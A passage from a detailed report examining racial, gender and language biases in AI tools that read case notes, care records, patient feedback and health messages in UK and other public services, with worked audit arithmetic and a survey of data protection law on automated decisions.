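Field and colleagues conclude that text did not worsen the overall racial disparities and may have reduced them. This conclusion is reasonable for all children taken together. The difference between the shares of Black and white children flagged fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points, and the difference in false flags also fell slightly.

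The conclusion is less convincing for the 29% of children in the test set who had notes. Among them, the racial gap in false flags more than doubled. The tool also became less likely to miss Black children whom the agency later removed, so whether the change was harmful depends on what a flag leads to. In the falls example, more flags for one group would mean more phone calls from a physiotherapist, but here they mean more investigations.

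The text also raised the tool's risk scores for families with notes. Among children with notes who were never removed, the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.2 out of 20. The tool always flagged a quarter of all children, so the overall false-flag rate hardly changed, and the text mainly shifted false flags towards families the agency already knew. Because this problem affects both Black and white families, comparing the two groups would not by itself reveal it.

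The outcome is also a problem because removal is the agency's own decision. If staff remove Black children too readily, a tool that predicts removals accurately will reproduce that bias.

### Names that software misses

The clearest evidence of racial bias came from a seemingly harmless task, finding people's names in case notes. If a court orders the agency to remove a child, staff could use name-finding software to search old notes for a grandmother or aunt who might take the child in. Field and colleagues tested four such tools on clients whose names were already in the county's database and appeared in the notes.

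All four tools found white clients' names more often than Black clients' names. In the notes on open cases, the widely used tool spaCy found 61.5% of Black clients' first names and 72.8% of white clients'. The best tool found 96.2% and 98.0%, a much smaller gap, but it still missed Black clients' names almost twice as often (3.8% compared with 2.0%). The tools tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, like "Precious" or "Ruby".

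If name-finding software misses a relative, a child could be placed with strangers unnecessarily. Such software is also commonly used to redact records, so the same weakness could leave more Black people's names in notes that are supposed to be anonymous.

Field and colleagues also tested software that works out which person or problem a phrase refers to. The best version scored 68.2% on notes about mostly white families and 66.8% on notes about mostly Black families. The two groups had only 31 and 49 notes, and Field and colleagues caution that such differences were not statistically significant. Their test on names had millions of examples, so even a one-point gap was significant. The lack of a significant difference on the harder task is therefore very weak evidence that the software treated the families equally.

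These tests are now more than three years old, and no one seems to have repeated them on child protection notes with newer models. The tools have also changed. In 2026 techUK, a trade body, told England's Department for Education that AI in children's social care was mostly used to summarise records, transcribe meetings and search existing data, and called these uses low-risk. That claim needs testing, because finding names would also have sounded low-risk. The best later test of summaries comes from adult social care.

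### The same care record with the gender changed

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used descriptions of older people's needs written by social workers in one London borough. Rickman had Llama 3, Meta's LLM, correct typing errors and then rewrite each description with the person's gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "her one-bedroom flat" became "his one-bedroom flat". He discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. He also left out descriptions that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable situation.

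That left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, giving 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, and T5 and BART in 2019. Facebook's researchers built the model in DWP's letter scanner from BART.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. The two older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health and described their conditions more directly, while its summaries of women more often understated their needs.

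Suppose a description says a person has heart failure and can't wash without help. A summary in the style Gemma used more for men might read, "He has heart failure and cannot wash himself." One in the style it used more for women might read, "She has some health problems but manages her personal care with support." (Both are invented.) Neither sentence is exactly false, so a social worker who checked the second against the original might well approve it. But a manager deciding who needs a daily visit would have less reason to choose her.

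Gemma's summaries were also more negative about men. Negative language in a care assessment often describes need, and councils allocate care according to need, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean the summaries were biased against men. Rickman used software to rate how positive or negative each summary was, but rejected one of his three rating tools because it gave different scores to the original descriptions when only the gender changed. An auditor who hadn't checked for this could have mistaken the tool's bias for bias in the summaries.

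The comparison has a weakness, because Llama 3 had rewritten all the texts and so was summarising its own wording. That might have made its summaries more consistent, although it is not obvious why it would make them more equal. Rickman measured the language of the summaries, not what social workers did after reading them, so the effect on people's care is a reasonable inference that nobody has yet tested.

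Both newer models are small and already out of date, so a council shouldn't choose between them on this evidence. That two models of similar size and age behaved so differently is more useful to know. A council could use Rickman's published code to run the same test on any summariser before buying it.

His result for Llama 3 is also unusual. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of 16 studies of gender bias (15 studies) found it. Studies that find no bias may be harder to publish, so the true proportion of biased models could be lower.

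### Emergency patients with different labels

Omar and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social or demographic description but not the clinical facts. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results from nine models, which more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Recommendations for mental health assessment increased six- to sevenfold for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified.

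The bias therefore led to too little care for some patients and unnecessary care for others. A poorer patient might miss a useful scan, and a gay man with a sprained ankle might get a psychiatric assessment he didn't need. A hospital that checked only whether disadvantaged patients received less care would overlook the unnecessary assessments.

A doctor would probably notice if a model suggested a psychiatric referral for a sprained ankle. A referral for a patient with chest pain and poor sleep would be harder to object to, because anxiety could plausibly explain the symptoms. The evidence of bias is that the model would not have suggested the referral if the same patient's notes had listed a different race or gender, but the doctor sees only the suggestion based on the actual notes.

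Results from one model may not apply to another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs and found that their biases varied with the task and the model. One of the three, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### What an AI reviewer left uncorrected

A single doctor can't see the alternative versions, so one option is to have another model detect bias. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* after testing ten LLMs, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

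In the main test, a model had to assign words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups, for example white patients and Black patients. A score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype, 0 means it showed no overall pattern, and −1 means it always did the reverse. The average score across 24 topics was 0.38, and ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 on patients' race.

In another test, the models wrote short profiles of two patients and decided which was more likely to follow medical advice. They favoured the more privileged group in about 66% of valid answers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

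These tasks differ from reading a case note because the models had to choose without any real evidence about the patients. The researchers also excluded answers that didn't fit the required format, presumably including any sensible refusals to choose. But case notes are often ambiguous, and a model that associates Black patients with non-compliance might rely on that association to interpret them. The researchers also changed the labels on real, de-identified hospital cases and report that ChatGPT-4o's recommendations were biased 90% of the time.

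Word associations were a poor guide to decisions. Bias about income and class was strong in the word test (0.56) but weak in decisions (0.12), while the reverse was true of religion (0.18 and 0.40). Jia and colleagues say in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in the paper are below 1, which means that stronger associations went with fewer discriminatory choices. They suggest that obvious bias may trigger the models' safety training while subtler bias gets past it. Whatever the reason, a hospital should test a model on the task it plans to use it for.

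In the reviewer experiment, GPT-4o checked and corrected DeepSeek-V3's answers to the word test. This lowered the average bias by 0.474 and succeeded in 75% of "categories", which probably means 18 of the 24 topics, since 75% of the six broad categories isn't a whole number. Significant bias remained in some of the other topics.

The average may overstate how well the reviewer worked. DeepSeek averaged 0.47 in the main test, so if it started from about the same level here, the reviewer brought its average to almost exactly zero. Any remaining stereotypes must then have been offset by topics on which the reviewer overcorrected and favoured the other group, and either kind of error could still affect patients.

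GPT-4o had scored nearly as badly as DeepSeek in the main test (0.45), so it is encouraging that it could correct so much. The instruction to look for bias may have mattered more than the use of a second model, since telling GPT-4o to be fair lowered its own score by 0.262. But the reviewer worked only on word lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect a summary that played down a woman's heart failure.

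Jia and colleagues conclude that clinicians must remain the final safeguard, but they did not test any clinicians. A clinician reading one recommendation also has less information about bias than the researchers had.

### AI summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, relies on the same safeguard. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and DBS added 6,431 last year. Employers must refer certain staff they consider dangerous, and DBS now gives its caseworkers an AI summary of each referral made through its online portal.

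In *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, Illingworth (2026) quotes at length from the transparency record that DBS published in October. The tool uses three models. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the summary, Amazon's Titan searches the documents for relevant passages, and a small Nvidia model describes any images. The tool produces a PDF that cites the source of each point. About 16 caseworkers use it for some 1,200 cases a month.

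DBS says that these caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. This is more believable than similar promises elsewhere because each caseworker gets about 75 cases a month, or three to four a day, which leaves roughly two hours per case if they do nothing else. By comparison, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that Home Office caseworkers don't have to check AI summaries of asylum cases against the original documents.

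DBS also lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little harsh, because checkers who read the whole file for a sample of cases could find mistakes. But the automated checks have the gap he describes. They test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found, so a summary can pass even if the search missed the most important page.

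Omissions matter most at this first stage. According to the Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS referrals guide*, staff decide whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person works or might work in a relevant job. If not, the case goes no further. DBS sends the evidence to anyone it intends to bar and gives them eight weeks to respond, but a child harmed by someone whose case closed too early had no such chance.

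DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. Illingworth reports that DBS has published no accuracy figure, so there are no separate figures for men and women or for different ethnic groups. The Home Office's asylum pilot did produce an overall figure. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the Home Office tool, says that 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use.

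A test like Rickman's would suit DBS well. Staff could take the 140 real cases, change the gender or the names throughout, and have the tool summarise both versions. If it described a male teaching assistant as having "grabbed" a child and a female one as having "held" the child, on the same evidence, DBS would know that the difference came from the model. Because each case is compared with an altered copy of itself, the test needs far fewer cases than comparing different people would. The test would not show whether employers describe or report men and women differently.

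### An audit by group

An auditor has to calculate recall separately for each group to find out whether software misses more people in one of them. For example, a council's software might read 10,000 care notes, 8,000 about people from the ethnic majority and 2,000 about people from a minority. In both groups, 5% of the notes describe someone who urgently needs help.

| | Truly urgent | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
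|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 400 | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| Minority | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The council could truthfully say its software finds 80% of urgent cases, even though the minority accounts for a fifth of the urgent cases and two fifths of the ones it misses.

Staff who read the flags one at a time have almost no chance of noticing this. If half of the flags in each group are false, the flags look equally reliable whoever they concern, and the 40 missed people never appear on the list. The only visible sign is that the minority accounts for 15% of the flags but 20% of the notes, which nobody would notice from a day's work.

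Reading every note wouldn't necessarily reveal the bias either. A team that found all 100 missed cases would count 60 from the majority and 40 from the minority, and might conclude that the software served the majority worse. The gap in miss rates appears only when someone divides each group's misses by its number of urgent cases.

The auditor also needs enough urgent cases. The approximation from the Nairobi trial works here too, with the recall in each group in place of the treatment failure rates. Without the trial's allowances for similar patients and lost contact, it gives these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a gap:

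| Recall in the two groups | Urgent cases needed per group | Notes to read per group if 5% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 60% | 47 | 940 |
| 85% and 75% | 247 | 4,900 |
| 85% and 80% | 902 | 18,000 |

With only 20 urgent cases per group, the system would most likely find 17 in one group and 12 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The council should also sample the two groups separately. A simple random sample would need about 4,700 notes to include 47 urgent cases from the minority, compared with 1,880 if the auditor drew 940 from each group.

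DBS could learn little about group differences from its test cases without swapping the identities in them. Even if all 140 cases contained serious evidence and were split evenly between men and women, 70 per group would be enough to detect a difference between 85% and 60%, but not between 85% and 75%.

An audit of recall should also report false flags by group, because better recall can come with more false flags, as it did for Black children with notes when Field and colleagues added text. The people who decide which notes are truly urgent may share the bias that the audit is meant to detect. If they tend to underestimate women's needs, they won't count it as an error when the software fails to flag those women. Removing names and pronouns before they read the notes would reduce this risk, though not where the original author had already played down the problem.

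The council can't do any of this without knowing which group each person belongs to. DWP removes protected characteristics from letters before its scanner classifies them, which may stop the model from using those characteristics directly. But redaction leaves differences in wording, such as "whooped" and "spanked", and an auditor would need to keep the group data separately to find out whether those differences affect the classifications.

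Staff can sometimes reduce a disparity that they can't measure. Field and colleagues cite research which found that, without caseworkers' oversight, a child protection tool could have led to a much higher rate of investigation for Black children than for white children. The caseworkers could disagree with a score because they had other information about the family. But when software never flags a person, staff have no case to review.

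If the audit finds a gap, the 40 missed notes are the best place to look for the cause. The council could change only the person's ethnicity or name in each note and run the software again. If the software now flags the note, it is treating the same facts differently. If it still misses the note, the auditor can look for wording that the software doesn't recognise, and add it. People who need help but have never had a note written about them won't be among the 40, so the council would have to find them another way, such as by comparing its records with the local population.

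## Sentiment analysis of patient feedback and community messages

Hospitals and health programmes use software to read feedback, which may come from people with no case notes. They often do this to detect a problem on a ward or in a district rather than to help the person who wrote. Khanbhai, Carenzo and colleagues report in *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback* (2025) that England's Friends and Family Test, a national patient survey, gathers about 1.3 million pieces of feedback a month. Sentiment analysis labels each comment positive, negative or neutral, or scores it from negative to positive, so that this much text can be counted.

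### One comment, three methods

Take an invented comment from a patient's daughter:

> Lovely staff, thank you all. The night nurse gave Mum another lady's tablets on Sunday and she didn't wake properly until Tuesday.

Suppose a word list scores "lovely" as +3 and "thank" as +2, and contains none of the comment's other words. The sum *s* is 5. VADER, a free tool designed for social media, converts such a sum to a score between −1 and +1:

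score = *s* ÷ √(*s*² + 15) = 5 ÷ √40 = 0.79

Anything from 0.05 upwards usually counts as positive, so this comment looks like high praise.

Khanbhai and colleagues use a support vector machine, a trained classifier that ignores word order and, like DWP's journal software, adds up learned weights. It might learn weights of +1.2 for "lovely", +0.8 for "thank" and −0.4 for "tablets". These add up to +1.6, well above zero, because most people who write "lovely" are pleased.

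An LLM's result depends on the question. If a hospital asks whether the comment is positive or negative, either answer is defensible, because the tone is warm but the event is alarming. If it asks whether the comment describes possible harm to a patient, the LLM will probably answer yes. Grateful relatives can describe a serious mistake politely, so a manager looking for harm should ask about it directly.

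Simple word lists also fail in more familiar ways, as these invented comments show:

| Comment | Words counted | Result | What the patient meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My biopsy was negative, so I can sleep again." | negative −2 | Negative | Relief |
| "Great, another four hours in a corridor." | great +3 | Positive | A sarcastic complaint |
| "The surgeon was brilliant. The pain that night was terrible and nobody came." | brilliant +3, terrible −3 | Neutral | Praise for one person and a serious complaint about the ward |

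*Text mining FFT data*, the report of an earlier NHS project, gives the example of a real patient comment, "I would like to thank you for working in these bad times", which some software may score as negative because of the word "bad".

That project also trained a classifier to place comments on a scale from very critical to very positive. It correctly classified 59% of the test comments, but only 52% of the 64 most critical ones and 20% of the mildly critical ones. Some of these errors may have been only one level off. The developers had so few comments at the two extremes that they merged each with the next level. Such shortages are common in training this kind of software, because the most serious comments tend to be the rarest.

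### Nine English health organisations

Khanbhai and colleagues developed their algorithm at a large London hospital trust, then tested it in nine other NHS organisations. At each, two people were to label 500 comments by theme and sentiment, then settle their disagreements. The coders included patient experience staff, clinicians and lay representatives. The researchers considered 75% accuracy acceptable. If the algorithm fell short, they added locally labelled comments to its training data.

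| Setting | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after | Theme, before | Theme, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community and mental health | 76% | 82% | 57% | 76% |
| Acute hospitals, first trust | 87% | 91% | 69% | 78% |
| Acute hospitals, second trust | 87% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| Children's services | 72% | 82% | 67% | 82% |
| General practice or community | 69% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The algorithm worked best in acute hospitals, where it had been developed, and local labelling helped everywhere. For the last four organisations, all acute trusts, the researchers say that no further labelling was necessary, but they report only that accuracy was above 75%. This is therefore little evidence that another mental health or children's service could use the algorithm without labelling its own comments.

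Khanbhai and colleagues don't report recall for negative comments, which is the share of those comments that the algorithm correctly identifies. A hospital would need this figure before relying on the algorithm to find problems, because an algorithm can have high overall accuracy and still miss many complaints.

Staff at three trusts noticed that the algorithm was mislabelling comments with words such as "nothing", "everything" and "OK". The researchers advised them to label another 500 comments, with equal numbers of each sentiment and plenty of examples of these words.

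More examples may not be enough, because "nothing" is praise in answer to "What could we do better?" but harsh criticism in answer to "What did we do well?" The researchers mixed answers to these two questions in the original training data, and the algorithm doesn't use the question. Including the question with each comment would probably help more.

Like DWP's journal software, the algorithm discards very common words. The researchers plan to test keeping some negations, which suggests the current version removes "not" and turns "The doctor was not helpful" into "doctor helpful".

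For long comments, especially in mental health and community services, the team added an option to split the text into shorter pieces and label each separately. This would stop praise for the surgeon from cancelling out the complaint about the night. It would also separate the daughter's thanks from her account of the wrong tablets, but the software might well label that account neutral because it has no obviously emotional words.

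### Tweets and news about Covid measures

Public health agencies may want to measure the mood of a whole population. Hutchinson (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, tested five readily available tools on Australian news items and tweets about measures such as masks and vaccines. Three, including VADER, were based on word lists, and the other two were Microsoft Azure's text analysis service and ChatGPT-4.

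Two people labelled 400 news items and 400 tweets. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.69 for news and 0.75 for tweets, where 1 is perfect. No tool's agreement with a human coder reached 0.5.

The human coder judged 280 of the 383 usable news items to be neutral. VADER, the best tool for that category, labelled only 120 of those 280 as neutral. Labelling every item neutral would have matched the human coder 73% of the time, whereas a hypothetical tool that combined the best result in each category would have matched only 48% of the time.

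Part of the problem is that the human coders judged attitudes to the health measure, while most of the tools measured the tone of the text. For example, one paraphrased tweet called it selfish not to wear a mask, which expresses support for masks in negative language. The researchers had also removed punctuation and common words, possibly including "not", before the analysis, which may have made all the tools look worse.

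Even with written instructions, ChatGPT-4 recognised only 55% of the positive tweets. The test used the version available in March 2024, so a current model might do much better. An agency would have to check that on its own texts, and specify in the instructions whose attitude it wants to measure and towards what.

ChatGPT-4 was better at describing the topics people discussed. Of 20 themes it identified, 13 closely matched the human analysis and seven partly matched it, although a single author judged the matches. This result gives some support for using an LLM to suggest topics that a person then checks against the original posts, but not for treating a sentiment score as a measurement of public opinion.

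The choice of search terms also affects measured sentiment. Human labellers rated 28% of tweets found with the word "vaccine" as positive, compared with 44% of those found with "booster". An agency that changed its search terms could easily mistake the resulting shift for a change in public opinion.

### How an average becomes an alert

Software produces an alert about a group, such as a ward or district, by averaging the scores of many texts and comparing the result with an earlier period. If the average falls by more than a set amount, a manager gets a message. DWP's journal software flags individual messages, but whether a message contributes to a group alert depends on how many other people wrote and what they said.

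Imagine a maternity ward that gets 400 comments a month, scored +1, 0 or −1. Women who speak fluent English write 380 of them, with an average of 0.70. The other 20 come from women who need an interpreter. Then the interpreting service breaks down:

| | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| 380 fluent English speakers, average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 women who need an interpreter, average | 0.60 | −0.60 |
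| Whole ward, average | 0.695 | 0.635 |

An alert that requires a fall of 0.10 would not have gone off even if all 20 women had written furious complaints, because the ward's average would have fallen by only 0.08. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch the change, but it would also cause a false alert about one month in seven, given typical variation between comments.

The hospital could average sentiment scores separately for patients who used an interpreter and those who did not, which would make the fall in scores obvious. It would need to record who used an interpreter, and separate averages would still not work for a group that sends two comments a month. Staff should therefore read every comment that may describe harm, whatever the ward's average score.

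A change in who responds can have the opposite effect and create an alert when care hasn't changed. Suppose that patients over 65 on another ward average 0.80 and younger patients average 0.40. The ward replaces its paper cards with a text message, and more younger people reply:

| | Over 65 | Younger | Ward average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cards | 300 comments | 100 comments | 0.70 |
| Text messages | 150 comments | 250 comments | 0.55 |

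The average falls by 0.15 and the manager gets an alert, although patients of each age are exactly as satisfied as before. It is more worrying that the score can also rise while care gets worse. If the ward went back to paper cards while care got worse for everyone, and the age groups' averages fell to 0.70 and 0.30, its overall score would rise from 0.55 to 0.60.

The usual correction is to give each group a fixed weight. If the hospital always counts older patients as 75% of the total, the score is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70 with either method of collection. Weighting corrects only for differences the hospital has recorded, and it can't represent people who never respond.

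Classification errors also make real changes look smaller. If the software's recall and specificity for complaints stay the same, then:

measured change = real change × (recall + specificity − 1)

Software with a recall of 60% and a specificity of 90% would detect only half of any change in the proportion of complaints. If complaints doubled from 10% to 20% of comments, the dashboard would show a rise from 15% to 20%. A new version with different error rates could also shift the average suddenly. The nine NHS organisations used four versions of the algorithm between them and asked patients different questions, so comparing their raw scores would be unwise.

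In *Automated analysis of free-text comments and dashboard representations in patient experience surveys*, Rivas, Tkacz and Antao (2019) criticised companies that sold dashboards of Friends and Family Test results as measures of quality in their own right. They argued that such data should always be considered alongside other information. Their own prototype showed the characteristics of people who had commented, so users could see which groups were missing. That display would help the maternity ward's manager, provided she looked at it before an alert arrived.

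### Risk categories for care providers

The Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of health and social care, combines many kinds of information into a judgement about each service. *Risk Categorisation*, its official transparency record from March 2026, describes a tool that produces about 46,000 scores a month. Inspectors use the scores to decide which services to assess first.

The calculation first produces a risk score, where possible, using separate models for adult social care, general practice, independent healthcare, and urgent and emergency care. Fixed rules then combine that score with the service's inspection rating to give a category of Medium, High or Very High. For example, a service is categorised as Very High if it is currently rated Inadequate or has been registered for at least two years without a rating.

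The models' data include information from whistleblowers, safeguarding concerns and feedback from the public, much of which presumably arrives as free text. But the record doesn't mention text analysis or explain how a written comment affects the score. Staff may code the comments first, or the models may just count them. In the only example, a service could move from Medium to High after several contacts in a month, which suggests that the number of contacts matters. If the models only count contacts, a report that staff had tied a resident to a bed would affect the score as much as a complaint about cold food.

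For services without a risk model, the category depends only on the inspection history. A service rated Good two years ago falls in the Medium category, however many complaints the regulator has received about it. Inspectors can see the main data behind a category and can override it if they have local information. These safeguards are useful, but they depend on an inspector looking closely at a service that the tool has not prioritised.

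The Care Quality Commission says it compares the categories with inspection results, but it publishes no figures. Even figures showing close agreement would mean little unless inspectors also visited a random sample of Medium services. Some agreement would also result from the rules themselves, because a service rated Inadequate at its last inspection is automatically Very High when inspectors return.

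The tool has no Low category, which is sensible because a Low rating would suggest to inspectors that a service is safe. The record lists only one risk, that inspectors won't use the tool, and doesn't mention that they might rely on the tool too much.

### Urgent messages to a maternal health service

Health programmes that answer individual questions need to know how urgent a message is, which sentiment analysis doesn't measure. Noora Health, a non-profit that works with hospitals in nine Indian states, receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora's software identifies possible emergencies for the nurses who reply. Most of the paper's authors work for Noora.

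The messages come in Hindi, English, Telugu, Kannada, Punjabi, Marathi and Odia. An LLM translates each one into English and then matches it to a list of 184 symptoms, using details such as the stage of pregnancy. Fixed rules written by clinicians determine whether the result is an emergency. For example, a burning feeling when passing urine during pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman has a fever.

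Jagga and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives on 427 messages, of which clinicians had judged 147 to be emergencies:

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| LLM decides, using a list of danger signs (the previous system) | 57% | 65% |
| LLM decides, using the clinicians' rules | 84% | 59% |
| LLM identifies symptoms, fixed rules decide (the new system) | 81% | 62% |

The clinicians' rules account for the improvement in recall, since the LLM did about as well when it applied the rules itself. Separating the steps lets staff trace each error. In one case, a pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The LLM correctly identified severe hypertension, but the system missed her because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians could fix that by widening the rule.

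The new system still missed about 28 of the 147 emergencies. Recall ranged from 73% in Punjabi (11 emergencies) to 87% in Telugu (23 emergencies), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The reference labels are also uncertain. Two clinicians agreed on 83% of messages in the full data set, and the senior clinician decided the rest. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a system for the Rwandan language Kinyarwanda, reports finding no validated instrument for judging urgency from a patient's own written words without a clinician asking questions.

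Since June 2026, Noora's new system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (19%). Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The system flagged 45% of the test messages, so emergencies are probably rarer in live use. That would normally increase the share of false alarms, which makes the drop surprising. The test messages may have been unusually difficult, or busy nurses may not correct every false flag. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure, and Noora is setting up a check of the nurses' corrections.

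Nurses also reported no increase in missed emergencies, but that is weak evidence for the same reason. If they were right about the flags and live recall matched the test, the system has missed about 5,500 emergencies, or one in every 23 unflagged messages. Nurses also answer unflagged messages, so the main danger is delay. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages should contain about 44 emergencies, enough for a reasonable estimate of how many the system misses.

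Clinicians have added 48 rules to the original 231 since the launch. Jagga and colleagues see it as an advantage that clinicians can add rules without an expensive new evaluation. But a new rule can still cause false alarms, and the live system now differs somewhat from the one they tested. Noora could store the symptoms identified in past messages and test new rules on them, which would cost almost nothing because it wouldn't need the LLM.

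Many Indian users type their own language in Roman letters. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied 3,153 messages to an unnamed Indian maternal health organisation and found that the best models made more errors on such text. They call this a critical safety blind spot, but the errors were mostly not missed emergencies:

| Average of four leading models | Indian or Nepali script | Roman letters |
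|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergencies labelled non-urgent | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-urgent messages recognised | 83.4% | 67.4% |

The models were less likely to dismiss an emergency message as non-urgent when it was written in Roman letters. They more often labelled it "insufficient information", which is safe if a nurse then asks the woman for details, but not if the service treats the message as unflagged. Converting the messages back to their original script before classification removed most of the gap.

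PROMPTS, a text-message service in English and Swahili run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health in Kenya, uses software to assign each question a topic and a priority. The software answers about 86% of questions and passes the rest to trained staff, who answer high-priority messages within a minute. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,139 women from 40 health facilities, half of which offered the service. PROMPTS slightly improved women's knowledge and preparation for birth, but had no significant effect on whether they sought care for danger signs.

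The trial tested the whole service, including its reminders and health advice, so it can't show how often the software ranks an urgent message too low. This error matters more at PROMPTS than at Noora, because the woman gets an automated reply instead of one from a nurse.

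## Who is answerable for a flag that no one reviewed

A pregnant woman whose urgent message gets an automated reply, or a patient whom screening software passed over, might reasonably ask who made that decision. The organisation will probably answer that its software only marks records for staff and doesn't decide anything. This answer matters legally because data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people rights against decisions that software makes alone. Those rights don't apply if a flag isn't a decision, or if a person was properly involved in the decision.

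### When a flag counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In their 2018 guidelines, EU data protection authorities cited effects on access to health services as an example. An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, it needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

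Organisations used to get round this simply by having a person take the last step. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed that loophole in December 2023 with its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A loan applicant who had been turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that the lender had made the decision.

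The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

The ruling concerned credit, and the Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. But the reasoning applies fairly easily to flags. The relevant facts are how often staff depart from the software's output and whether they have anything else to base a judgement on.

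The UK has since moved from prohibiting automated decisions to permitting them with safeguards, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026). The change was made by section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions, let them challenge the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

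The relaxation changes little for most software that reads clinical or benefit records, because the old prohibition still applies to "special category" data, with narrow exceptions much like the EU's. That category includes health data, such as doctors' notes and claimants' messages about suicide.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has not finished its guidance on the subject. It consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the final version was due in the summer, but the ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq doesn't expect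 the code to take effect before 2027.

The draft gives some idea of the regulator's thinking. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) says the ICO expects businesses to assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and to be cautious about tools that make final decisions rather than just analyse data. It also wants recruiters to review their tools for bias every month. A hospital that flags patients has at least as much reason to review its tools that often.

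Under the EU's 2018 guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that it took place, which is difficult without records of what the reviewer saw and did.

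Meaningful human involvement can also fail to stop an error. The summariser at the London practice could correct the draft, so the review would probably pass the legal test even though the practice filed the false summary. Passing the test shows that a person could change the result, but it is little evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions, so it may be more useful to people the software has missed. It applies to hospitals and benefit offices in the EU, but not to DWP.

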